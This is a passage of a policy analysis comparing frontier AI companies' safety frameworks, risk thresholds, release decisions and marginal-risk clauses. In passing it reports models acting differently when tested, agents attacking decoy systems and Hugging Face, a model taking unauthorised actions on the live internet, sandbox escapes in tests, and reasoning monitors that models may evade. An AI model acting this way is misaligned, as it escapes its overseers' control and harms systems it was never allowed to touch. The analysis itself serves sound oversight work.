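A later edit suggests that no such limit existed. In August 2025 xAI focused on requests that carried a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This lowered the bar for severity considerably, but the limit of one in 20 stayed the same. OpenAI likewise hardly changed its capability descriptions when it lowered its own bar for severe harm.

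The passage about 100 deaths is the closest xAI came to stating a level of risk, because it gives a probability in words and a severity in numbers. However, xAI used it to decide which user requests should trigger stronger safeguards, not whether to release a model.

#### Honesty as a proxy for control

The MASK limit is further from a level of risk. A model could lie in 49 per cent of the test cases and still pass, and the rate doesn't indicate what harm the lies might do. xAI reasoned that a tendency to deceive or flatter could make a loss of control more likely. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The objection is largely right, because an AI system that seriously threatened human control would probably tell the truth on a test it recognised. xAI acknowledged that models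 may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

The copy of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on LessWrong also criticises how xAI treated Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. xAI argued that the model's MASK results were not a serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant, but the written limit made no exception for coding models.

Meta also uses MASK. Its example of an acceptance criterion is a score of at least 40 per cent, which applies once a model has certain abilities, such as completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. If the score measures honesty, Meta's example is looser than xAI's limit. But it is better designed in one respect, because it takes account of a model's abilities, and dishonesty matters more in a more capable model.

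#### What replaced the numbers

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June, no longer includes either limit and closely follows the EU code. xAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm, reviews the risk tiers for each kind of systemic risk, adds a safety margin, and proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. It doesn't publish the tiers or the size of the margin, and it no longer names the benchmarks it uses.

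The replacement is better in principle, because xAI now proposes to judge the scale and probability of the harm that remains after safeguards, which a refusal rate can't measure. But it is less informative for the public. In 2025 outsiders could at least ask whether a model had answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, whereas "acceptable" gives them no such threshold to ask about. The AI Office may have received the details in confidence.

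xAI's account of cyber risk changed as well. In December 2025, xAI relied on its models' basic training to refuse criminal requests, on the grounds that outside tests placed them below a human professional at offensive hacking. This worked rather like a capability threshold, since the argument would fail once a model caught up. Six months later the company wrote that frontier models can already give meaningful help with developing exploits and running attacks. It now also relies on moderation filters and monitoring, but it has not published the level of ability at which it would withhold a model.

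### NVIDIA's scores and Naver's matrices

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA would assess a frontier model, although the company was not developing one at the time. NVIDIA first puts a model into one of five categories according to its abilities, intended use and autonomy. A frontier model goes into the highest category because it has a wide variety of undefined capabilities. The category is "correlated to the maximum permissible harm", but the category descriptions don't state how much harm is permitted. The category mainly determines who must approve the model. For the highest category, an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve a detailed risk assessment.

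In that assessment, NVIDIA gives each hazard a score between 1 and 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other four factors runs from 0.5 to 2, with higher values for harms that are permanent, instantaneous, hidden or random.

The formula leaves out the size of the harm, though it resembles probability times severity. It can therefore give the same score to two risks that nobody would accept or reject on the same terms, as two invented examples show. A biological attack that has a very low probability, has permanent and instantaneous effects, and is hidden and random scores 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2), or 16. A shop's chatbot that very often quotes the wrong price scores 4 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1), also 16, if the problem is intermittent, comes on rapidly, is hard to detect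 and occurs uniformly.

In Simkin and colleagues' template, the score for a disinformation hazard falls from 49 to 5 once the developer blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and adds a hidden watermark. (These figures are presumably only illustrative, since the published scale can't produce a score of 49. The nearest is 48.) NVIDIA compares the residual score with the original, which shows how much the safeguards helped but not whether 5 is low enough. Simkin and colleagues think the exact size of a single risk "does not provide much insight" and consider comparisons between models and types of risk more valuable. This is reasonable for engineers deciding where to spend their effort, but a release decision also needs a maximum acceptable score.

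The *AI Safety Framework (ASF)*, the first from the South Korean company Naver, used a risk assessment scale for loss of control and a matrix for misuse. Naver said it would assess its most capable systems every three months, and again if a system's capabilities grew more than sixfold. Anthropic's first policy used the same multiple as a safety buffer. Naver's sixfold threshold determines when to retest a system but does not define an unacceptable result.

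Naver's matrix sets out how to manage each system, such as one designed to develop biochemical materials, based on the system's purpose and its need for safety measures. A conventional risk matrix instead plots likelihood against severity, and an organisation can mark some of the cells as unacceptable.

Naver has since moved further from the question of severe risk. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, has a new taxonomy of risks and an "AI Impact Assessment Matrix". Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that the company widened its attention from models to the services people use, including a shopping agent. That suits a business whose customers mostly use AI inside its own products. But the Seoul pledge was about the severe risks of frontier models, and reviewing a shopping service is unlikely to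 establish how much of that risk Naver would tolerate.

### Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Magic and Cohere

METR found capability thresholds in the frameworks of Microsoft, Amazon, Magic and the Emirati company G42. Microsoft and G42 also set conditions for halting both deployment and development, while Amazon and Magic each omit conditions for halting at least one of them.

METR notes that Magic, like xAI, relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers. A benchmark score can show that a model writes excellent code, but either developer would need further assumptions about attackers and victims to estimate how much harm to expect.

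Cohere's framework differs from these four. METR found no capability thresholds in it and groups it with NVIDIA's, because both emphasise risks in particular domains and don't focus only on catastrophes. With this approach, a company can manage ordinary business risks well, such as a customer-service model leaking personal data, without setting a threshold for severe harm.

### How reviewers marked the frameworks

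METR's December 2025 comparison records whether each of twelve frameworks contains a given element, but does not rate quality. METR chose elements that recur across the frameworks, such as security for model weights, which it found in eleven. This method works well for showing what the industry has in common, but it could easily miss a limit on risk that only one company had adopted.

Other reviewers based their standards on what companies in dangerous industries do. For instance, the 2025 assessment that criticised the vague commitments in twelve frameworks used 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. By that standard, a missing risk limit counts as a defect even if no AI company has one.

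The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) graded five companies in July 2025 and has the most detailed scores for risk tolerance. The first three rows below each count for about a third of the score for whether a company defined its tolerance. That score makes up 80 per cent of the total in the last row, and the score for the process of setting the tolerance makes up the other 20 per cent.

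| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance defined at least in words for most risks | 25% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Tolerance at least partly in numbers, as a scenario with a probability | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Tolerance fully in numbers, with severity and probability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Process for setting the tolerance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
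| **Total for risk tolerance** | **7%** | **16%** | **3%** | **24%** | **57%** |

The reviewers must have read xAI's draft, because the finished framework came out a month later. xAI's score of 50 per cent for stating a risk tolerance fully in numbers still looks generous. If the draft resembled the August version, the reviewers probably counted the answer rate as a probability, but it is the probability that a model answers a question, not that anyone comes to harm. Meta's 90 per cent for stating a tolerance in words is easier to defend, because Meta had named the outcomes it wanted to prevent, though it had not said how unlikely they had to be.

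xAI scored well for stating a risk tolerance but poorly on the rest of its risk analysis. Risk tolerance makes up 35 per cent of the institute's wider category for analysing and evaluating risk, in which xAI and Google DeepMind both received 31 per cent. Those scores imply that xAI received only about 17 per cent for everything else in the category, against about 46 per cent for Google DeepMind. xAI had stated limits but few of the procedures needed to apply them, while Google DeepMind had more of the procedures but little in the way of stated limits.

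xAI did well in the institute's ranking, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the company's thresholds "near-meaningless" and argues that meeting them would be little evidence of safety. The two reviews covered different versions of the framework and used different criteria. The institute gave credit for stating a tolerance at all, while the post assessed whether a model within the stated limits would be safe.

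Reviewers also disagree about how much credit developers should get for an implied risk tolerance. Raman and colleagues accept that a capability threshold can imply a tolerance, but they don't think it necessarily replaces an estimate of risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have detailed capability thresholds, but they earned little credit for an implied tolerance under the Future of Life Institute's criteria. The institute's stricter marking is fairer here, because outsiders would need to know how a company set its tolerance to work out an implied limit, and none of the five companies earned any credit for explaining this.

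In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, first released in February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and sorted the unsolved problems into three types: those where scientists don't yet agree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where companies have not done what everyone agrees they should. The paper does not grade any company.

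These types help explain the institute's marks. The missing probabilities are at least partly a scientific problem, since experts disagree about how to estimate the chance of an AI-assisted attack. The zeros for process are harder to excuse, because a company doesn't need new science to explain why it chose one threshold over another, and the Seoul text had called for that explanation.

### The count

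The latest known framework from each of the twelve companies is classified by the kind of statement that decides whether a model with dangerous abilities may go ahead. A framework that mixes several kinds is counted in the row for the most specific one. The classifications for Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Magic and Cohere rely on METR's comparison of December 2025, and any of these companies may have revised its framework since. Naver's classification relies mainly on its first framework.

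| Main kind of statement | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical level of risk, with probability and severity | None | 0 |
| Level of risk in words that limits both probability and severity | None | 0 |
| Capability threshold, usually with safeguard requirements | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Magic | 8 |
| "Acceptable" risk, judged against unpublished tiers | xAI | 1 |
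| Score or matrix that ranks risks | NVIDIA, Naver | 2 |
| Management of risks by domain, without capability thresholds | Cohere | 1 |

METR counted nine frameworks with capability thresholds. Its count differs from this one because it included xAI. The 2025 versions of xAI's framework compared its models' hacking skills with those of a human professional, which may be why METR included it, but xAI based deployment decisions on limits for rates measured in tests. If this count had stopped in December 2025, xAI would have had its own row for numerical limits on test results, and the first two rows would still have been empty.

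The counts of zero depend on requiring a stated level of risk to include both likelihood and severity. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on biological threats describes a risk threshold as a quantitative level of unacceptable risk, "such as the likelihood or severity of an outcome". If severity alone were enough, OpenAI's figure of thousands of deaths or grave injuries might qualify.

A more generous count would include companies that describe a level of risk in undefined terms. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI refer to "acceptable" levels. That makes at least four companies. There may be more, because METR's comparison doesn't show whether the five frameworks classified from it contain similar phrases. Anthropic would also count if it were bound by its own recommendation that users should not become "significantly more likely"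 to cause a catastrophe.

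## What did developers decide when a model reached a threshold?

A developer whose framework does not state a level of risk could still have one in mind when it decides whether to release a model. Developers explain these decisions in system cards and risk reports, which they publish with or between releases. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI justified releases by citing their safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic also rated the remaining risk in words, but it did not specify a rating that would stop a release.

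### Two precautionary ratings in 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections to a model when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold for these protections was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific background in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but it applied the protections because it couldn't rule that out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some tests related to such weapons, including tasks on acquiring a virus. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

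Anthropic called the decision precautionary and had planned it since the launch of the previous model. But Anthropic had less choice than "precautionary" suggests. As it explained at the time, its policy requires the higher standard unless it has determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous help as it is written. They initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic added slower but more powerful monitoring, rewards for people who report universal jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, so that Anthropic would probably notice a thief copying the very large files of model weights.

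To justify the release, Anthropic checked its measures against the seven criteria of its own deployment standard and concluded that they made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Its testers had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which it said it had fixes. This reasoning applies a safeguard requirement and relies on a judgement of how strong the safeguards are, not an estimate of how likely somebody is to succeed despite them. Anthropic had considered part of that estimate, since it listed the number of potential attackers among the uncertainties it would keep reviewing. It withheld details of its threat scenarios to avoid encouraging misuse, but that is a much weaker reason for not stating how much risk it would accept than for keeping the scenarios secret.

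In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of those safeguards, its biological classifiers, had not run on contractors' conversations with its models between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the company's August risk report. For eleven months, those conversations lacked the main safeguard behind the release decision. The extra danger may have been small if the contractors were few and well vetted, or large if they weren't. A rule that only requires filters to be on would be broken in either case, so a breach doesn't show how much the danger increased.

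OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product that OpenAI classified as having High biological capability. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for High if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but it activated the safeguards for that level as a precaution and launched the product.

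*ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, points out that OpenAI didn't say whether it had put in place the security controls its framework requires for High models. It adds that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. This is a serious weakness when a developer uses safeguards to justify a release, because outsiders then need to be able to check them.

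As a precaution, both companies treated their models as dangerous. To decide how much danger remained with the safeguards on, they relied on a judgement that the safeguards were adequate.

The precautionary status has also lasted. Sixteen months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Claude Mythos 5.1, a far stronger model, had passed the equivalent threshold, now called CB-1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.221. The company says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. That is sensible, since the answer wouldn't change what the company does, but it makes the quality of the safeguards even more important.

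### OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. A model can reach that level in cybersecurity if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI could not rule out the rating on 7 August 2026 and confirmed it on 1 September.

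The evidence was much stronger than in 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. On this test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full administrator rights on a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

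OpenAI considered two routes to severe harm. In the first, criminals use the model. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Separate classifiers provide further protection, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions. It planned to extend that access to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

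In the second route, the model itself takes harmful actions without permission. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol targeted the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore accepted some loss of usefulness.

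The company justified releasing Astra by saying that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a phrase from its framework. This goes further than listing safeguards because it is a claim about the risk that remains with them in place. But *Path to Astra* gives neither an estimate of that risk nor a limit to compare it with. Most of its figures show that Astra is safer than Sol on a particular test.

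An improvement over an earlier model does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Sol failed to refuse 41 per cent of jailbreak requests and Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent, almost a fivefold improvement. But if an average successful request to Astra could do ten times as much damage, the risk would be about twice as high as before, counting only the change in refusals. The classifiers and access limits might more than offset that increase, but OpenAI would have to estimate their combined effect to know.

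One of the extra layers, OpenAI's new monitors, may also be weaker than it looks. The monitors depend partly on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's results, a model can behave better in tests while becoming harder to monitor through that reasoning.

#### What the threshold changed

OpenAI's threshold led it to pause some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. The company then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that made stronger safeguards urgent. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI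 had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped progress on safety.

This fell short of the framework's rule for a Critical model, which is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High because it might be, and by the same logic the rule applied to Astra from 7 August, although OpenAI could argue that it did not apply until the rating was confirmed on 1 September.

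It is also unclear whether OpenAI set the standard for Critical safeguards before it saw the results. *Path to Astra* both describes the safeguards a Critical model needs and says that Astra's are good enough for release. The requirements are reasonable. They include robustly preventing criminals from using Astra for the attacks that define the threshold, and quickly containing any harmful action the model takes on its own. But a standard written during the assessment constrains a company less than one written beforehand.

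### How Mythos 5 stayed below Anthropic's threshold

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the form for general use, blocks dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Claude Mythos 5, which is for a small number of trusted partners. It judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced actors but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

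The two findings are compatible because CB-2 requires more than significant help. The model must be able to replace the rare expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons, so that a well-resourced team could carry out the whole project without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a team has a 1% chance of success alone and a 5% chance with a leading specialist. A model that raises the chance to 3% triples the risk from that team but doesn't replace the specialist, so it stays below the threshold. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic had reassured readers that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet give well-resourced actors uplift in producing novel weapons. The June finding removed much of that reassurance, but the conclusion on CB-2 did not change.

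Anthropic published detailed evidence for the same decision about Mythos 5.1 in September. Biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the score for help comparable to a world-leading expert's. Anthropic found that the model rarely had new ideas, gave optimistic plans until someone challenged them, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

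Another exercise is harder to reconcile with the finding. Five teams, each including a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Teams with a specialist in plant disease scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from that of the generalists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise was small, and the specialists were not necessarily among the world's best. But the model largely substituted for scarce expertise, which is the criterion for CB-2.

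Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty about its conclusion. It restricted the model's help with dual-use biology research anyway, as it had for Mythos 5. It therefore justified the release by judging that the model's capability was below one threshold and that the safeguards for another, CB-1, made the catastrophic risk from known weapons "low, but still not negligible".

#### How firm are the tests behind the thresholds?

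Several of Anthropic's judgements rested on evidence it weighed after seeing the results. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic nevertheless ranked Opus 5 lower on CB-2 in its *System Card* (2026) for the model, partly because of a small experiment in which models had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and nothing in another, because it got stuck checking its own work. The experiment is useful evidence about how the models handle long projects, but it included only three runs, and a developer might fix such a habit fairly easily.

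Anthropic also changed what counted as "high concern" on a test of whether models can design DNA that evades manufacturers' screening. In July, a model reached that level if its designs evaded every screening method for at least one pathogen. In September, it had to meet all the test's criteria, for all ten pathogens, on every method. The company doubts that the test measures real danger and plans to drop it. Because the limit moved between releases, it wasn't fixed in advance, but the change didn't affect the release because Anthropic was already treating the model as having CB-1 capabilities.

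Anthropic treated uncertainty about harmful manipulation less cautiously. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range for Tier 2, one of the company's thresholds for this risk, on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people. Those objections are fair, but uncertainty about a threshold had led Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4, and the card's summary mentions none that followed from the manipulation result.

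### What do "very low" and "low" mean?

In its 2026 documents, Anthropic assesses capabilities and safeguards and also rates, in words, the residual risk of catastrophic harm with those safeguards in place. To use these ratings as a release rule, Anthropic would have to choose the highest rating it will accept.

The rating for misalignment, the danger that a model works against its developer's intentions, has changed the most. Anthropic (2025) rated this risk as very low, but "not completely negligible", in a pilot report on Opus 4. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk for Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic again chose "very low" for Opus 5. It raised the rating to "low" in its August risk report and repeated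 that rating on 1 September in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

"Very low" must therefore cover a range, since the risk rose at least once without leaving it. The width of that range matters because the August change would be tenfold if "very low" meant a chance of one in 10,000 a year and "low" meant one in 1,000, but only a doubling if they meant one in 1,000 and one in 500. Anthropic attaches no probability to either term in the summaries of its February report or its system cards.

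The February report is more specific about severity. Its main concern is sabotage that would increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. It describes the probability of such sabotage only in words, from "very unlikely" if models can't reliably do complex tasks and people closely review their output, to "highly plausible" if models work like senior technical staff with very little oversight.

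Other ratings worsened too:

| Risk | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (called "sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but still not negligible |

Sources count these changes differently. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that report, says that two of the four ratings worsened, though neither rose above "low", and that automated research stayed at "low". The September card likewise says that Anthropic "continue[s]" to rate automated research as low. Either the rating had already changed earlier in the year, or Anthropic uses "low" loosely enough to include "very low". The February report supports the second explanation, because it rates two risks "very low but not negligible", one "very low"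 and one "low", then concludes that risks "are low" for all four.

Outside reviewers can examine the arguments behind a rating even when its meaning is vague. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, reviewed the February verdict on automated research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support "very low". Anthropic says METR's later tests of Mythos 5.1 were consistent with the company's assessment of that model. But a reviewer who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in 2,000 can't say whether that contradicts "very low", because Anthropic hasn't defined the term.

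#### Why the lower confidence didn't stop a release

Anthropic attributed the new misalignment rating to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the three intrusions Anthropic disclosed in July happened because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. The UK AI Security Institute reported a fourth incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The incidents show that Anthropic had been too confident about what its models would do in a setting it hadn't planned for. They aren't direct evidence of how the public versions behave, because the models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards.

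The new rating did not prevent the release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, partly because Anthropic's system cards assess how each new model changes the risk described in the latest risk report. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat better than earlier models at acting covertly, but Anthropic concluded that this did not raise the risk beyond its August assessment, which was already "low". Under this method, every new model can pass even if the baseline level of risk rises from one report to the next.

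The other part of the explanation is that Anthropic weighs risks against benefits. In February it argued that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and being a leading company let it do beneficial things. A change from "very low" to "low" doesn't require Anthropic to revisit that argument.

Anthropic's closest equivalent to a risk limit may be the word "low". In its policy, Anthropic describes its industry-wide recommendations as what it would take to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", and in the April report on Mythos Preview it warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. According to the September card, when a model has crossed a threshold, the company may have the safeguards "necessary to keep the risks low". The wording in the July card was "necessary to deploy safely". The newer wording is closer to a risk threshold,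 but the policy doesn't rule out a release if a rating rises to "moderate".

The incidents led Anthropic to halt outside cyber evaluations and pause some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly and had no plans to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. Keeping that model private limits who can misuse it, but the misalignment rating also covers models used only inside a company, where they may help write its code and train their successors.

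## May a developer accept more risk because a competitor already has?

A developer can judge a model against a fixed limit or against other models already available. The second method measures marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds. A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax its safeguards or proceed with a model because others have already released comparably risky ones. Paragraph IV of the Seoul pledge requires a company to compare residual risk with its own thresholds and makes no exception for what competitors do. Several signatories nevertheless take competitors into account.

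### One model, two baselines

In the invented biological case, the developer's unfiltered model raises each of 200 attackers' chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, and the limit is 0.001 added attacks a year. Suppose a competitor has already released an unfiltered model that raises the chance to 2.8 in 100,000.

| Baseline | Uplift per attempt from the developer's unfiltered model | Added attacks a year | Result |
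|---|---|---|---|
| A world without such models | 2 in 100,000 | 0.004 | Four times the limit |
| A world with the competitor's model | 0.2 in 100,000 | 0.0004 | Below the limit |

The model and the limit are the same in both rows, but under the second baseline the developer could release the model without filters.

The problem gets worse if two companies release identical unfiltered models in the same week. If only one withdrew its model, the world would be no safer, so each can claim to add no risk. Yet together they have added 0.004 attacks a year, and on this way of counting neither is responsible for any of them.

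Both baselines are legitimate. The first measures how much danger AI has created, and the second measures what this release would change. Some comparison with existing tools is uncontroversial. For example, a model that only repeats a textbook doesn't need special safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum considers frameworks especially valuable for models that create "heightened marginal risk" and aren't merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. The comparison becomes a problem when the existing tools include recently released frontier models, because the baseline then rises with every release.

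### OpenAI's three conditions

OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline. It compares a model with the tools of 2021 when rating its biological capability, and with other companies' current models when judging whether its safeguards are good enough.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework adds an explicit marginal-risk clause. It applies if another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the risk in the world as a whole and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that capability, on three conditions:

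- OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from using the clause to become the least careful developer, but the minimum it sets depends on how weak the least careful competitor's safeguards are. If that competitor has no filters, filters that remove a tenth of the uplift are "more protective". The limit on risk therefore depends mostly on the first condition, and OpenAI doesn't define a meaningful increase. OpenAI would also have to judge a competitor's safeguards from outside, and it has a commercial interest in finding them weak.

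Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it, and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's public summary for the EU code contains no such clause, so even if the company relaxed its Preparedness Framework requirements, it would still have to keep residual risk within its unpublished "acceptable" levels. The clause may also change, since The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

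### Google DeepMind and Meta

When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the second version of its framework, it described security as a collective-action problem, in which one company's measures lose much of their social value if other companies don't apply them too. A thief who wants the weights of a powerful model will try the company with the weakest protection. Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

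This reservation was broader than OpenAI's. It didn't require a competitor to have released anything dangerous, and Google DeepMind didn't promise to announce a change or to stay more careful than the least careful company. Under version 3.1, from April 2026, Google DeepMind considers other companies' models in more specific ways, when deciding how much security a model needs and whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable.

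Under their old wording, Meta's thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If a competitor's model already enabled that scenario, Meta could have argued that its own did not do so uniquely. The wording would have worked like a marginal-risk clause, but without requiring Meta to confirm the facts or tell the public.

Version 2 largely closes this gap because two models can both "substantially contribute" to a scenario, although part of the Critical level still uses the older phrase. A competitor's release also can't remove an outcome from Meta's list, because Meta compares outcomes only with what people could do without general-purpose AI.

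### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy implied that it would pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop at a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Version 3.0, from February 2026, made the pledge depend on competitors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would not stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or superior one.

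On this account, Anthropic's condition depends on how capable the competitor's model is, whereas OpenAI's clause depends on how well the competitor protects its model. A competitor with a capable, well-protected model could therefore release Anthropic from its duty to pause without triggering OpenAI's clause.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic adds in its new policy that responsible developers who paused alone would lose their ability to do safety research.

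People disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by someone who takes significant responsibility for it, points out that earlier versions of the policy reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if others didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy quotes an earlier description of such commitments, in which a company would delay development "if needed" to have its safeguards ready in time. The commenter finds it odd to add an unspoken exception for when others don't delay.

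In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the old commitments as promises that people relied on. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break them, but argues that the change has made trust and coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the commitments, which is a fair defence against the charge of deception. It does less to answer Mowshowitz's point about trust, because other companies and governments now have to assume that a developer may withdraw any similar pledge when it becomes a burden.

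### Comparisons in the EU code

The EU code also contains two comparisons, both narrower than the companies' clauses. Appendix 2 of the safety chapter defines a "similarly safe or safer" model by comparing it with a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code was published or have passed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. In either case, there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. This requirement is easy to meet for a company's own models but usually hard for a competitor's, unless the competitor has published the weights.

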